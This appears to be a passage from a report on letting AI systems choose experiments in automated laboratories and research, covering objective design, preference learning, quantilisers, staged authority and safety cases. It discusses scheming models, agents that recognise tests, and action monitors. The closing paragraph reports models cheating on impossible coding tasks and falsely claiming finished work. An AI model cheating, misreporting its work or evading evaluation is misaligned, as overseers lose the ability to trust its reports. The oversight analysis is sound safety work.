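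The argument starts from how researchers find out whether they have succeeded. Capabilities researchers can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers need to know whether a model will do something harmful once people are using it, and they can't safely find out by letting it try. They have to use proxies instead, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, then judge how much the results reveal about the model people will use. In other sciences, further experiments often correct bad judgements, but an overoptimistic judgement about a powerful model could lead a company to release it before anyone noticed the mistake.

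Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Steering involves deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. Experts can disagree about these decisions, and people may make systematic mistakes. An agent trained to win their approval for its research plans could therefore learn to make the same mistakes.

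#### Ten papers with one assumption

Breadth matters because experiments can share a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If all ten rely on the same assumption, together they are weaker evidence than they seem.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the model is scheming and a 10% chance that the experiments' shared assumption is wrong. Each experiment would catch a scheming model half the time if the assumption is right and never if it is wrong. A model that isn't scheming always passes. Suppose all ten experiments find nothing.

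| Evidence | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten clean results, treated as independent | 0.1% |
| Ten clean results, allowing for the shared assumption | 9.2% |
| An eleventh clean result of the same kind | 9.1% |
| An eleventh clean result that doesn't need the assumption | 4.8% |

Considered separately, the two possible eleventh experiments look almost equally good, because one would catch a scheming model 45% of the time and the other 50%. After the first ten experiments, however, one of them would add almost nothing, while the other would nearly halve the remaining risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make this problem worse, because agents that share training data and weights are likely to share errors too. Some of the shared assumptions will also be unknown, so a selector can't subtract the overlap as the chemist's software did with tests A and B.

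#### Do selectors favour what is easy to measure?

A selector can favour measurable work even when it has no bias against the alternative. Suppose it considers ten capabilities projects and ten alignment projects. The two groups have the same average value, and true values within each group vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. A short trial measures the value of a capabilities project with an error of 0.5 points, and that of an alignment project with an error of 2 points. If the selector picks the project with the best trial in each group, the capabilities project will be 1.38 points better than average and the alignment project only 0.69. (Both figures are averages, with all values and errors normally distributed.)

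Choosing the capabilities project is therefore reasonable if the two projects are unrelated. But more capable models may make alignment research more urgent, and an individual project's score doesn't include that effect. A series of individually reasonable choices could leave the programme badly unbalanced.

There is little direct evidence that selectors are shifting research in this way. Hao and colleagues found that research using AI moves towards the areas with the most data, but people made those choices. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, argue that the returns to AI tools differ between fields and between stages of research. They contrast biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, which has few anomalies to learn from. They also contrast strong tools for design with subtler tools for generating questions. Such differences would give laboratories a reason to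 automate some work sooner, but they don't show that laboratories would neglect the rest.

Wen and colleagues argue that automation could help the neglected work. They say alignment has far more promising directions than researchers, so well-specified problems take time away from vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement. Agents that take over the well-specified problems would free people for the rest. Wen and colleagues also think a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help agents work on problems that nobody can grade. Bowkis and colleagues are less confident of this, because researchers can't directly check whether a skill carries over to a task they can't evaluate.

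Automation could increase the amount of hard-to-measure research while reducing its share of the total. Suppose a team works 400 hours a week, 240 of them on measurable problems and 160 on hard-to-measure ones. Agents then take over the measurable problems and spend 2,400 hours a week on them. People can spend all 400 of their hours on the hard-to-measure problems, up from 160, but that work's share of all research hours falls from 40% to 14%. The team is much better off if the need for this work doesn't depend on what the agents produce, but it may fall further behind if every advance by the agents raises new questions that only people can judge.

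People also have to check what the agents produce. If every ten hours of agent work required one hour of human review, checking would take up all 240 hours the team had saved. Wen and colleagues report that they can understand and verify their agents' ideas in far less time than they would have needed to come up with them. But they expect ideas that are harder to verify to emerge eventually if agents optimise only for results. Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers are more likely to miss mistakes when they must hurry through large volumes of AI-generated research.

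## Correcting the objective during a campaign

A laboratory rarely knows everything it cares about before the first results come in. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory, an incomplete score can stay useful if people revise it before the search leaves the region where the score is reliable. They can compare results and let the software infer their trade-offs from the comparisons, keep several objectives separate, or let an AI system rewrite the score. They can also leave the score unchanged and search less hard.

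### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to choose between two results than to write a formula that ranks all results. The software can estimate such a formula from their choices.

In one version of the example with two hot vials, the chemist set κ, the weight on the risk of a burst vial, to 1, although her real preference was 2. Suppose the software shows her both vials with their expected improvement, information gain and risk, and she picks toluene. Toluene scores higher only if κ is above 1.55, so her choice rules out her own setting. The software then shows her an imaginary tetrahydrofuran vial with a 1% risk instead of 2%, and she prefers it to toluene. That vial scores higher only if κ is below 3.27, so her two answers place κ between 1.55 and 3.27.

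#### The Optometrist algorithm

In 2015, a team from Google and the fusion company Tri Alpha Energy ran experiments this way without any written objective. Baltz, Trask and colleagues (2017), in *Achievement of Sustained Net Plasma Heating in a Fusion Experiment*, call their method the Optometrist algorithm, after the eye examiner who asks which of two lenses is clearer. They had no agreed measure of a good plasma, and nobody knew exactly which settings would damage the machine. The method works as follows:

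1. The team reduces more than a thousand machine settings to about 20 combined ones.
2. Each morning, an operator repeats a few recent shots and picks the best as the reference.
3. The software changes the combined settings by random percentages, and the machine fires a new shot.
4. The operator looks at plots of both shots and decides whether the new one is better, worse or about the same.
5. Unless it is worse, the new shot becomes the reference. The software takes bigger steps if the operator is accepting too many shots and smaller ones if the operator is accepting too few.

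The operator first tried to keep the plasma stable for longer and ignored its temperature. Some shots then showed brief rises in total energy, so the operator began pursuing those instead. After 150 shots over seven days, the best shot gained more than 0.1 megawatts, whereas a typical shot lost between 0.6 and 1 megawatt. Three repeats also showed rising energy. A selector with stability as its fixed objective might have passed over the shots that led to this result.

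The team didn't run another search for comparison, so it's unclear how much the operator's choices added to the random steps. The operator could also reject settings that gave an excellent plasma but seemed likely to damage the machine. This kept the search from moving further toward dangerous settings, but it couldn't protect the machine from the shot it had just fired.

#### Modelling what people want

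The Optometrist algorithm uses each answer only to choose the next reference. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, keep all the answers and fit a model to them. One Gaussian process predicts the outcomes *y* of an experiment, and a second predicts *g*(*y*), how much the person values those outcomes. The second model learns from choices through the formula

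$$P(\text{person prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g(y_1) - g(y_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\lambda}\right)$$

Here λ describes how inconsistent the answers are. If one outcome is better by exactly λ, the person picks it 76% of the time. Because the model allows for this inconsistency, one odd answer doesn't overturn the rest.

With two separate models, the software can ask the chemist to compare outcomes that it has only predicted, so the chemist can answer a series of questions in one sitting instead of waiting for an experiment between them. The software chooses the pair whose better member has the highest expected value, 𝔼[max{*g*(*y*₁), *g*(*y*₂)}]. For example, a pair with known values of 3 and 4 scores 4, and a pair with independent values of 4 ± 2 each scores 5.1, so the software chooses the second pair. This concentrates the questions on outcomes that could be the best. In simulated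 problems such as designing a vehicle, the method did much better than approaches that compared finished designs or explored every possible trade-off.

Comparisons can also extend a chemist's judgement to a list too long for anyone to read. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of 100,000 molecules for drugs that act on either of two proteins. Such searches often score molecules by binding affinity, an estimate of how tightly a molecule attaches to the protein. In this study, a chemist also saw properties such as molecular weight and predicted liver damage, and chose between two molecules at a time. The 2,200 choices took about ten hours, or 16 seconds each.

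The test measured how many known drugs the search found after examining 6% of the list. For EGFR, a protein involved in some cancers, the search found about 42% of the 37 drugs, compared with 22% for the best search by affinity alone. For a dopamine receptor, it found 37 of 58, while the best search by affinity found none.

Those differences are large, but the search with preferences also used more properties, so the comparison doesn't show how much the chemist's choices added. A comparison with a hand-written score that used the same properties would have shown this. Known drugs differ from other molecules in these properties, as Dang and colleagues confirmed, so the test favours any search that uses them. Only one chemist took part, and the team ran the search twice for the first protein and once for the second.

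#### Comments instead of choices

Choosing between pairs of results is a slow way to express a simple rule. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lets people write comments instead. A language model uses the comments to label pairs of past results, and a Gaussian process learns from the labels. Twenty experiments make 190 pairs. If eight of the results exceed 5 bar, the comment "never above 5 bar" is enough to label the 96 pairs that have one result above the limit and one within it.

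LILO did better than methods based on comparisons alone, especially when people gave little feedback. But the tests used preset preferences, including those of imaginary people such as an office worker and a summer athlete judging the temperature of a room. Real people's comments may be vaguer or contradict one another. The Gaussian process allows for random errors in the labels, but if the language model consistently misread a comment in the same way, the mistake would look like a firm preference.

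All of these methods can learn the wrong trade-off if people don't see everything that matters. If the chemist's screen left out the risk of a burst vial, she would choose tetrahydrofuran, and the software would count each similar choice as more evidence that she wanted experiments with that risk. If she can write comments, she can at least ask about the pressure, but the language model can't label past results by pressure if nobody recorded it.

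### Keeping several objectives open

The chemist can also postpone the choice. Instead of combining yield and safety margin into one score, the software can look for results on the Pareto front, which no other result matches or beats on every objective. Suppose she has four results:

| Run | Yield | Safety margin | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 3.0 bar | Yes |
| 2 | 80% | 2.0 bar | Yes |
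| 3 | 90% | 0.5 bar | Yes |
| 4 | 75% | 1.5 bar | No, run 2 is better on both |

The usual way to choose the next experiment is to plot the results and measure the area covering all combinations of yield and margin that the front equals or beats. The selector picks the run predicted to enlarge this area most. A run with a predicted yield of 70% and a margin of 2.8 bar would add 10 × 0.8 = 8 units, and one with a yield of 85% and a margin of 1.5 bar would add 5 × 1 = 5. A selector that ignores uncertainty would choose the first run.

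*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) recommends a single combined score when people can state their preferences in advance, and a front when they want to study the trade-offs. The laboratory then has to choose among the results on the front, and their number grows quickly with the number of objectives. Among 100 random results with independent objectives, an average of 5 lie on the front with two objectives, 14 with three and 44 with five. Lin and colleagues add that mapping the whole front is inefficient, because people usually care about only part of it. As a compromise, *BoTier* (2025) lets people rank their objectives in tiers. The chemist could put yield in the first tier and the amount of catalyst in the second, without deciding how many points of yield a gram of catalyst is worth.

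#### Using the front to test a proxy

Plotting objectives against each other can also expose a poor proxy. Liu and Kalinin (2025), in *The Power of the Pareto Front*, used software to adjust a microscope that scans a surface with a fine tip. They tried both the height difference and the correlation as measures of how well the forward and backward scans of each line agreed. The correlation stayed near the same value for good and bad scans, while the height difference varied smoothly with quality, so they preferred the height difference. A wide spread alone doesn't make a good proxy, since a measure dominated by noise would also vary widely.

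Liu and Kalinin's main experiment had three objectives, one of which rewarded gentle contact to protect the tip and the sample. On a test sample with a regular pattern of trenches, only about 3% of the pixels affected this objective, so it varied little and had little influence on the search. As a separate precaution, before the search began, they had measured which settings pressed the tip too hard and excluded them.

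#### Searching for the right formulation

In *Towards Autonomous Experimentation*, Khatamsaz, Wagner and colleagues (2025) search for the objective itself. They wanted an alloy for turbine blades and considered four properties: ductility, strength, density and the temperature range over which the alloy solidifies. Each way of weighting these properties is a different problem formulation. The software solves one formulation to produce an alloy, which a person compares with earlier ones. A Gaussian process then predicts which formulation would lead to an alloy the person likes better, and the software solves that one next. If the person's preferences change, the earlier solutions remain useful.

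The demonstration took place entirely on a computer, with fixed formulas in place of the person. In 30 repeats, the software quickly found formulations close to the best. The winning alloy had a strength of 207 megapascals, just above 200, beyond which extra strength added little to the formula's score. This shows that the search works when preferences are precise and stable. It doesn't test changing preferences, which are the main reason for using the method. Because the preferences were already in a formula, the software could also have maximised that formula directly.

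Khatamsaz and colleagues also describe a real campaign to develop tungsten alloys for use above 2,000 °C, which some of them worked on. The team began with requirements for tungsten content, crystal structure, strength and solidification. In the second batch, it raised the required melting temperature and added tests for ductility. In the third, it lowered the required strength from 50 to 40 megapascals to favour ductility. It switched to a combined score in the fourth batch, then added the metal rhenium and new criteria for 3D printing in the fifth.

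A search over formulations could have found the change in the third batch, which was a trade-off between two listed properties, but not the change in the second, because ductility wasn't on the original list. Pareto fronts have the same limit, because they let people put off choosing the weights for as long as they like but cover only the properties someone has listed.

### Letting an AI system revise the objective

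SAGA, which Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) present in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, can add attributes that people left out. It starts from a goal in plain language, such as designing a safe and potent antibiotic. An outer loop revises the objective, and an inner loop searches for the best candidates under the current version:

1. A planner proposes properties to score, based on the goal and the results so far.
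2. An implementer looks up ways to calculate each property, then writes and tests the code. If it finds no reliable way, it asks the planner to change the plan.
3. An optimiser runs the inner loop. It generates candidates, scores them, keeps the best and repeats.
4. An analyser examines the scores and the candidates and reports any problems to the planner, which starts the next round.

Scientists can take part at three levels. In co-pilot mode, they can change both the analyser's report and the planner's new objectives. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the report, and the planner decides how to respond. In autopilot mode, the system runs without them.

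#### Antibiotics with a fixed and a changing objective

Du and colleagues tested the outer loop by removing it, which left the objective fixed. The optimiser then raised predicted antibiotic activity but lowered drug-likeness, a measure of how closely a molecule's basic properties resemble those of existing drugs. The full system detected this trade-off without human input, and also found that many top candidates contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planner added a score for metabolic stability and a drug-likeness filter, and more candidates then passed the final evaluation.

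The system had no access to the evaluation measures while it ran, which makes the comparison fairer. But drug-likeness is a standard measure in this field, so a language model could easily predict that it would be part of the evaluation. The result shows that SAGA can restore a missing term that experts would expect, but not that it would identify an unusual one.

Fixed objectives caused similar problems in other design tasks. In a search for magnets without rare-earth elements, the optimiser focused too heavily on magnetisation and supply risk and neglected stability. In the design of a chemical separation process, a system that maximised only purity added equipment that did nothing, because its score didn't include equipment cost. SAGA added that cost to the score.

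In the antibiotic work, chemists also made SAGA's top 28 compounds and tested them on *E. coli*. Four cut bacterial growth by more than 80% at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane more permeable. The team then found the lowest effective dose of each of the four and tested it on two kinds of human cell. Only one compound showed minimal toxicity to both.

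Du and colleagues describe that compound, which needed the full 128 micrograms, as a starting point whose potency and permeability need to improve. The most potent of the four needed 16. The objective had penalised predicted toxicity from the beginning, so toxicity among the other three suggests that the prediction was a weak proxy, which adding new terms doesn't fix. The laboratory test can't show whether revising the objective helped, because the team didn't make any compounds from the fixed objective for comparison.

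A test on nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, assessed the quality of the revised score more directly. Three of 24 designs bound to their target. SAGA's combined score separated these three from the rest with a p-value of 0.03, while no single measure was significant at the 0.05 level. This is weak evidence because only three designs succeeded.

#### Who checks the revised objective?

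When SAGA runs on autopilot, one part writes the objective and another decides whether the candidates have met the goal. If neither part accounts for a hazard, the system will report success despite it. Revising the objective can also raise the score without improving anything. In the chemist's example, deleting the risk term raises the top score from 2.25 to 5.39 because the selector switches to the vial more likely to burst. Comparing scores from before and after a revision therefore can't show whether the revision was good.

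Adding a sensible term to an objective can weaken an existing one. If a score is the average of safety and one other term, adding eight more terms of equal weight cuts safety's share from 50% to 10%. For antibiotics, SAGA multiplied the scores together, so that a score near zero on any of them would make the overall score low. Some of its other tasks used weighted sums, in which a term can lose influence as others are added.

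Experts later confirmed that SAGA had calculated metabolic stability correctly. That checks the code, but someone also has to judge whether the objective's list of terms is complete. On most of the computed measures, autopilot did about as well as the modes that involve people. People may still be necessary, because an omission that none of those measures covers could go unnoticed. SAGA is also limited to properties that software can calculate. If chemists care about a property that software can't calculate, the implementer sends it back to the planner, which has to find a substitute or drop it.

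A laboratory could let the system add stricter requirements without approval, as long as existing terms keep their weight. Deleting a term, lowering a penalty or widening a limit would require a person's approval. The software would have to enforce this rule because people can bypass approval too, as the researcher did in the dye screen by raising the injection limit. The laboratory could also hide one measure from the system that revises the objective, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner did with their research agents.

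### Limiting the search

A laboratory can also assume that the score is still incomplete and make the selector more cautious. *Inverse Reward Design*, the source of the lava example, treats the written objective as evidence about what the designer wants:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M})\, P(w^*)$$

Here *w̃* is the set of weights the designer wrote down, *M̃* is the situation she had in mind, and *w*\* is the set of weights she really wants. The method assumes that she probably wrote weights that would work well in *M̃*.

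Suppose the chemist wrote her score without a risk term for the list that stopped at 60 °C, where κ made no difference. The omission is then no evidence that she doesn't care about the risk. If the software thinks a κ of 0 and a κ of 2 equally likely and the laboratory adds the vials at 100 °C, the scores are:

| | κ = 0 | κ = 2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toluene, 100 °C | 2.45 | 2.25 | 2.35 | 2.25 |
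| Tetrahydrofuran, 100 °C | 5.39 | 1.39 | 3.39 | 1.39 |

A selector that uses the average still runs tetrahydrofuran, even though it includes κ = 2 as a possibility. *Inverse Reward Design* therefore combines the inference with cautious planning, which here means choosing the vial with the better worst case.

This kind of caution can stall a campaign. If the software allowed for any κ up to 40, toluene's worst case would be −1.55. Repeating a safe run that gains nothing would score −0.5, the penalty for an hour of robot time, so the selector would repeat the safe run instead. The software also needs to have risk on its list of attributes before it can treat its weight as uncertain.

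#### Drawing from the top tenth

Quantilisers, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, don't need such a list. They start from a base distribution, which is a way of picking candidates that people consider acceptable, such as drawing at random from conditions that chemists normally use. The software ranks these candidates by score, keeps the top fraction *q* and draws one of them at random. No candidate is then more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so for any kind of harm

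$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[\text{harm}] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\text{harm}]$$

This applies even to harms that nobody has thought of. If one of 10,000 candidates is dangerous and the score wrongly ranks it first, a quantiliser drawing from the top 10% has only a one in 1,000 chance of running it on each draw.

In the earlier example where hidden hazard had a correlation of 0.6 with the score, quantilisers would compare with maximisers as follows:

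| How the software picks | Mean score | Unacceptable | Guaranteed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole list | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| At random from the top half | 0.80 | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| At random from the top 10% | 1.75 | 13% | 23% |
| At random from the top 1% | 2.67 | 31% | None |
| The best of 100 | 2.5 | 28% | None |
| The best of 10,000 | 3.9 | 65% | None |

Drawing from the top 10% instead of taking the best of 100 lowers the mean score from 2.5 to 1.75 and more than halves the share of unacceptable picks. The actual share is well below the ceiling because the ceiling is calculated for the worst case, where every unacceptable candidate is in the top 10%. A longer list makes a maximiser more dangerous but has almost no effect on a quantiliser. With *q* at 1%, the ceiling exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

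A 13% share of unacceptable experiments may be tolerable if each one wastes a day, but the laboratory still needs hard constraints if "unacceptable" means an injury, because 13% is then far too high. The ceiling applies to each draw separately, so a campaign of 100 runs at the ceiling would include about 13 unacceptable experiments.

The guarantee is weak when the base distribution contains many unacceptable candidates. If software generates new reactions as candidates and 20% of them are unacceptable, every candidate in the top 10% could be unacceptable, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on the risk. A laboratory can make the base distribution safer by restricting it to conditions that chemists have used before, but the selector will then never choose anything they haven't tried.

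## What evidence would justify giving a selector more authority

A better objective or a more cautious search changes which experiments a selector picks, while its authority determines which of those it may start without a person's approval. A laboratory that doesn't fully trust the selector's objective can therefore limit the damage by granting authority slowly, as evidence comes in.

### How much authority selectors have in late 2026

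Several groups have published scales of autonomy, but the same number means different things on different scales. King's scale has six levels, from 0 to 5, based on how much people intervene in the scientific process. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) describes five, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. In *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), level 4 means operating within a predefined safe domain. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* defines level 5 as full autonomy and gives A-Lab as an example, although A-Lab's software chose only the recipes.

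A laboratory therefore can't determine from a level which experiments its selector may start. King also wants reliability and risk reported separately, because a Level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work.

In physical laboratories, the set of permitted experiments is usually small. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that self-driving laboratories still depend on controlled search spaces. Canty and colleagues add that laboratories deploy some of these systems conservatively to reduce risk.

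Research agents that work on computers have more freedom. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, which is level 4 on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at level 5, where the system would also identify the problem and deploy the solution by itself. This percentage measures who does the work, so it could reach 100% at level 4 while people still choose every task.

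At OpenAI, people also set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but high-level planning was a very small share of the agents' output. People intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

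A more recent study covers 12 August to 29 October. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's researchers still use the company's models mainly as assistants, as Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

### A sequence of tests

Suppose the chemist wants her selector to run vials overnight without approval. She could test it in five steps, starting with those that put nothing at risk.

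| Test | What a pass supports | What remains unknown | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay a finished campaign | The selector finds good conditions in few runs | How it behaves outside the recorded conditions | Published practice |
| Plant known bad candidates | It rejects hazards that people know about | Whether it rejects unfamiliar hazards | Inference |
| Let it propose while people decide | People agree with its choices | Whether people notice bad choices | Approval is published practice; recording a reason for each veto is inference |
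| Audit outcomes the objective omits | Gains in the score don't come at the expense of those outcomes | Effects that nobody measures | Published metrics; using them as a gate is inference |
| Run unattended in a small, reversible set | It works safely in that set | Whether it would be safe in a larger one | Published practice |

The order of the steps is also an inference. No laboratory has shown that this sequence prevents accidents.

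#### Replaying a finished campaign

In a replay, the selector chooses from experiments that the laboratory has already run, and the software returns the recorded results. Liu and colleagues tested their agent this way after the dye screen. When the budget allowed enough injections, the agent reached the best condition earlier than a random order would on average.

A random order is a weak baseline for judging a selector. With twelve candidates, it reaches the best one after 6.5 runs on average, so a fairer test would also compare the selector with a standard optimiser and a chemist.

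A replay also provides almost no evidence about safety. If people avoided dangerous conditions in the original campaign, the selector can't choose them in the replay, so even 300 replayed runs without a violation don't show that it would avoid them in a new campaign. Feasibility is hard to test too, because physical failures such as a dropped vial can't occur in a replay. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) points out this limit in work on a selector that takes purchasing and stock into account, which was evaluated on existing reaction data, not in a new campaign on automated hardware.

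#### Planting bad candidates

The chemist can add candidates that she knows are bad and see whether the selector picks them. Each should score well apart from its fault, or the selector may reject it for an unrelated reason. The tetrahydrofuran vial at 100 °C is a good choice because a selector without a risk term ranks it first. If the selector picks a bad candidate, the software must intercept the order before it reaches the equipment.

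Research agents may also recognise when they are being tested. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for hidden objectives and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Planted candidates therefore need ordinary names and realistic records.

#### Recording why people say no

In the third step, the selector proposes experiments and people decide whether to run them. Suppose the chemist reviews 200 proposals, vetoes 30 and records her reasons. (These numbers are invented.)

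| Reason for the veto | Number | Does the objective cover it? | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much pressure in a sealed vial | 14 | No | Add a risk term or a hard constraint |
| The starting material won't dissolve | 6 | Yes, but the model predicted that it would | Improve the solubility model |
| The run would use up a scarce catalyst | 5 | No | Add a term for stock |
| Reasons that occurred once | 5 | Varies | Wait for more cases |

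If the objective weighted pressure properly and the model predicted it well, high-pressure vials would rarely reach the top of the list. Fourteen vetoes for pressure therefore mean that the score does not match the chemist's judgment of pressure among the candidates the selector would run. The third column shows whether the objective omits pressure or the model predicts it badly. If the objective includes pressure and the predictions are accurate, the weight is probably wrong.

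She should record every reason that applies, because a vial with too much pressure may also waste catalyst, and that second problem could otherwise stay hidden until she fixes the first. She then needs new proposals, since the new objective will lead to different choices.

Rare reasons are easy to miss. In a sample of 200 proposals, a reason that applies to 2% of proposals has a 98% chance of appearing at least once, while one that applies to 0.1% has an 18% chance.

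The method also depends on people reading what they approve. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report on an internal Anthropic study, reports that in some teams, reading everything from interactive sessions with Claude could take more than half the working week. If reviewers approve proposals without reading them, the selector already has the authority the laboratory thinks it is withholding. The chemist can check for this by adding known bad proposals to the queue without telling the reviewers.

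Some of a researcher's vetoes of the selector's proposals will be mistakes. She can estimate how many by running a random sample of the vetoed experiments that are harmless. If these do as well as the approved ones, her reasons for rejecting them may be habits that don't belong in the objective.

#### Auditing what the score leaves out

An audit measures outcomes that don't affect the score, such as peak pressure, waste, remaining stock and whether repeating an experiment gives the same result. In their survey, Chen and colleagues favour judging selectors by cost, constraint violations, reproducibility and how well they handle instrument drift. *Safe-SDL* adds incidents per hour of operation, the share of safe operations wrongly flagged as unsafe, and the time from detecting a hazard to acting on it.

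One audit isn't enough to justify giving a selector more authority, because an early audit can be reassuring even if true value falls later, as in the four-attribute laboratory. Some measurements should also stay hidden from the people who maintain the objective, who might otherwise adjust the score until it passes the audit.

#### Running unattended

The first unattended runs should come from a short list of experiments that the laboratory can undo or easily repeat. Measuring finished samples is a good start if there is plenty of each. Heating a familiar mixture well below its boiling point could come next.

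This step also tests whether the system recovers from faults. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* criticises designs that assume almost perfect automation, because misaligned robots and software faults often interrupt real work and can cause cascading failures. The chemist could deliberately create a harmless fault, such as a missing vial, and check that the system stops instead of pouring solvent onto the bench.

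### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the selector completes *n* runs and none violates a limit. If each run has the same probability *p* of a violation and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The last column below assumes A-Lab's pace of 353 recipes in 17 days.

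| Clean runs | Upper bound on the violation rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.4 days |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 years |

Three hundred clean runs put an upper bound on a selector's violation rate but don't provide an estimate of it. A selector that never violates a limit will always produce 300 clean runs, but one with a violation rate of 0.5% will also produce them 22% of the time.

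The formula is easy to misuse. Thirty vials on one heating plate share a thermometer, so a fault may affect all of them or none. If faults do occur that way, 300 runs on ten plates count as only ten independent runs, and the upper bound is 26%. Even when the runs are independent, if the laboratory notices only half of the violations, 300 runs with no recorded violations support an upper bound of 2%, not 1%. The chemist can estimate the detection rate by planting faults and counting how many the auditors find.

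Restarting the count after each violation is worse. A selector with a true violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. But if the laboratory keeps restarting, it will eventually see 300 clean runs in a row, after about 1,900 runs and 19 violations on average. The laboratory should fix the number of runs in advance and count every violation. One violation in 300 runs gives an upper bound of 1.6%, and a plan that allows for one violation needs about 470 runs to support a bound of 1%.

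Research agents take so many actions that even a tiny rate of blocked actions adds up to a large number. Mint reports that a monitor checked more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. The monitor may have blocked some harmless actions and allowed some harmful ones. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. The software that picks those 50 also has a scoring problem, because it may give low priority to a kind of harm it wasn't instructed to look for.

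#### When the record no longer applies

The bound holds only for runs like those in the record. If the laboratory adds new candidates, the selector may choose untried experiments. Suppose 10% of its choices now come from outside the old list. In the worst case, all of them violate a limit, so a 1% bound on the overall violation rate rises to about 11%. Adding more candidates of the same kind can also raise the risk, because the top scorer on a longer list tends to be more extreme.

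If the objective changes, the selector will choose different experiments from the same list. For example, giving yield more weight may lead it to choose the hottest permitted conditions, which it used to avoid. New equipment changes the result of the same choice, as when a replacement heater overshoots by 10 °C.

The conditions can also change without anyone deciding it. Chen and colleagues note that instruments drift and reagents vary between batches. The selector also refits its model after every result, so its 300th choice may be unlike its 30th. A laboratory can compare recent choices with those in the record and return to supervised runs when the two differ too much.

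If only the heater is new, the old runs are still evidence about which solvents dissolve the starting material, but they are no longer good evidence about temperature.

#### Harms too rare to count

A record of clean runs can't establish that a very rare accident is rare enough. If a laboratory would accept a serious injury no more than once in a million runs, it would need 3 million clean runs, which would take nearly 400 years at A-Lab's pace.

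Physical limits can provide much of the assurance that clean runs alone cannot. Suppose 3,000 clean runs support a rate of at most 0.1% for excess pressure, and separate tests support a chance of at most 0.1% that the relief valve fails to open. If the two failures are independent, they would coincide at most about once in a million runs. The chemist can test the valve with compressed gas in an empty vessel, without waiting for dangerous reactions. Smaller vials also reduce the harm from a burst.

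### Safety cases and their critics

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues. In a post on research acceleration that month, OpenAI said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

Li proposes that any such argument state both the claim that the evidence supports and the stronger claim that it doesn't. The chemist could claim that the selector may heat the twelve listed mixtures to 60 °C overnight, with a violation rate below 1%. Her evidence would be 300 independent clean runs on the same equipment and the results of the planted tests and audits. This evidence wouldn't support the stronger claim that the selector is safe at 100 °C or with new solvents. Stating both claims prevents evidence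 about one set of experiments from gradually being used to justify another.

Safety cases can look stronger than they are. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the risks of automated research. METR doubted the evidence from staff surveys because it had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to similar questions. It also thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. Laboratories could make a similar mistake by requiring a safety case only for unattended runs, if reviewers already approve almost everything in supervised runs.

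Outsiders may also be unable to check the evidence. Diario Popular reports that in METR's later study of Anthropic, the company sought to protect confidential information by removing most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions. METR warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than usual.

Bowkis and colleagues more broadly criticize safety assessments that rely on research by AI agents. If people train agents to produce work that reviewers approve, the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes unlike those of people, and the same error may affect many pieces of evidence. They cite tests of two earlier models on difficult tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples.

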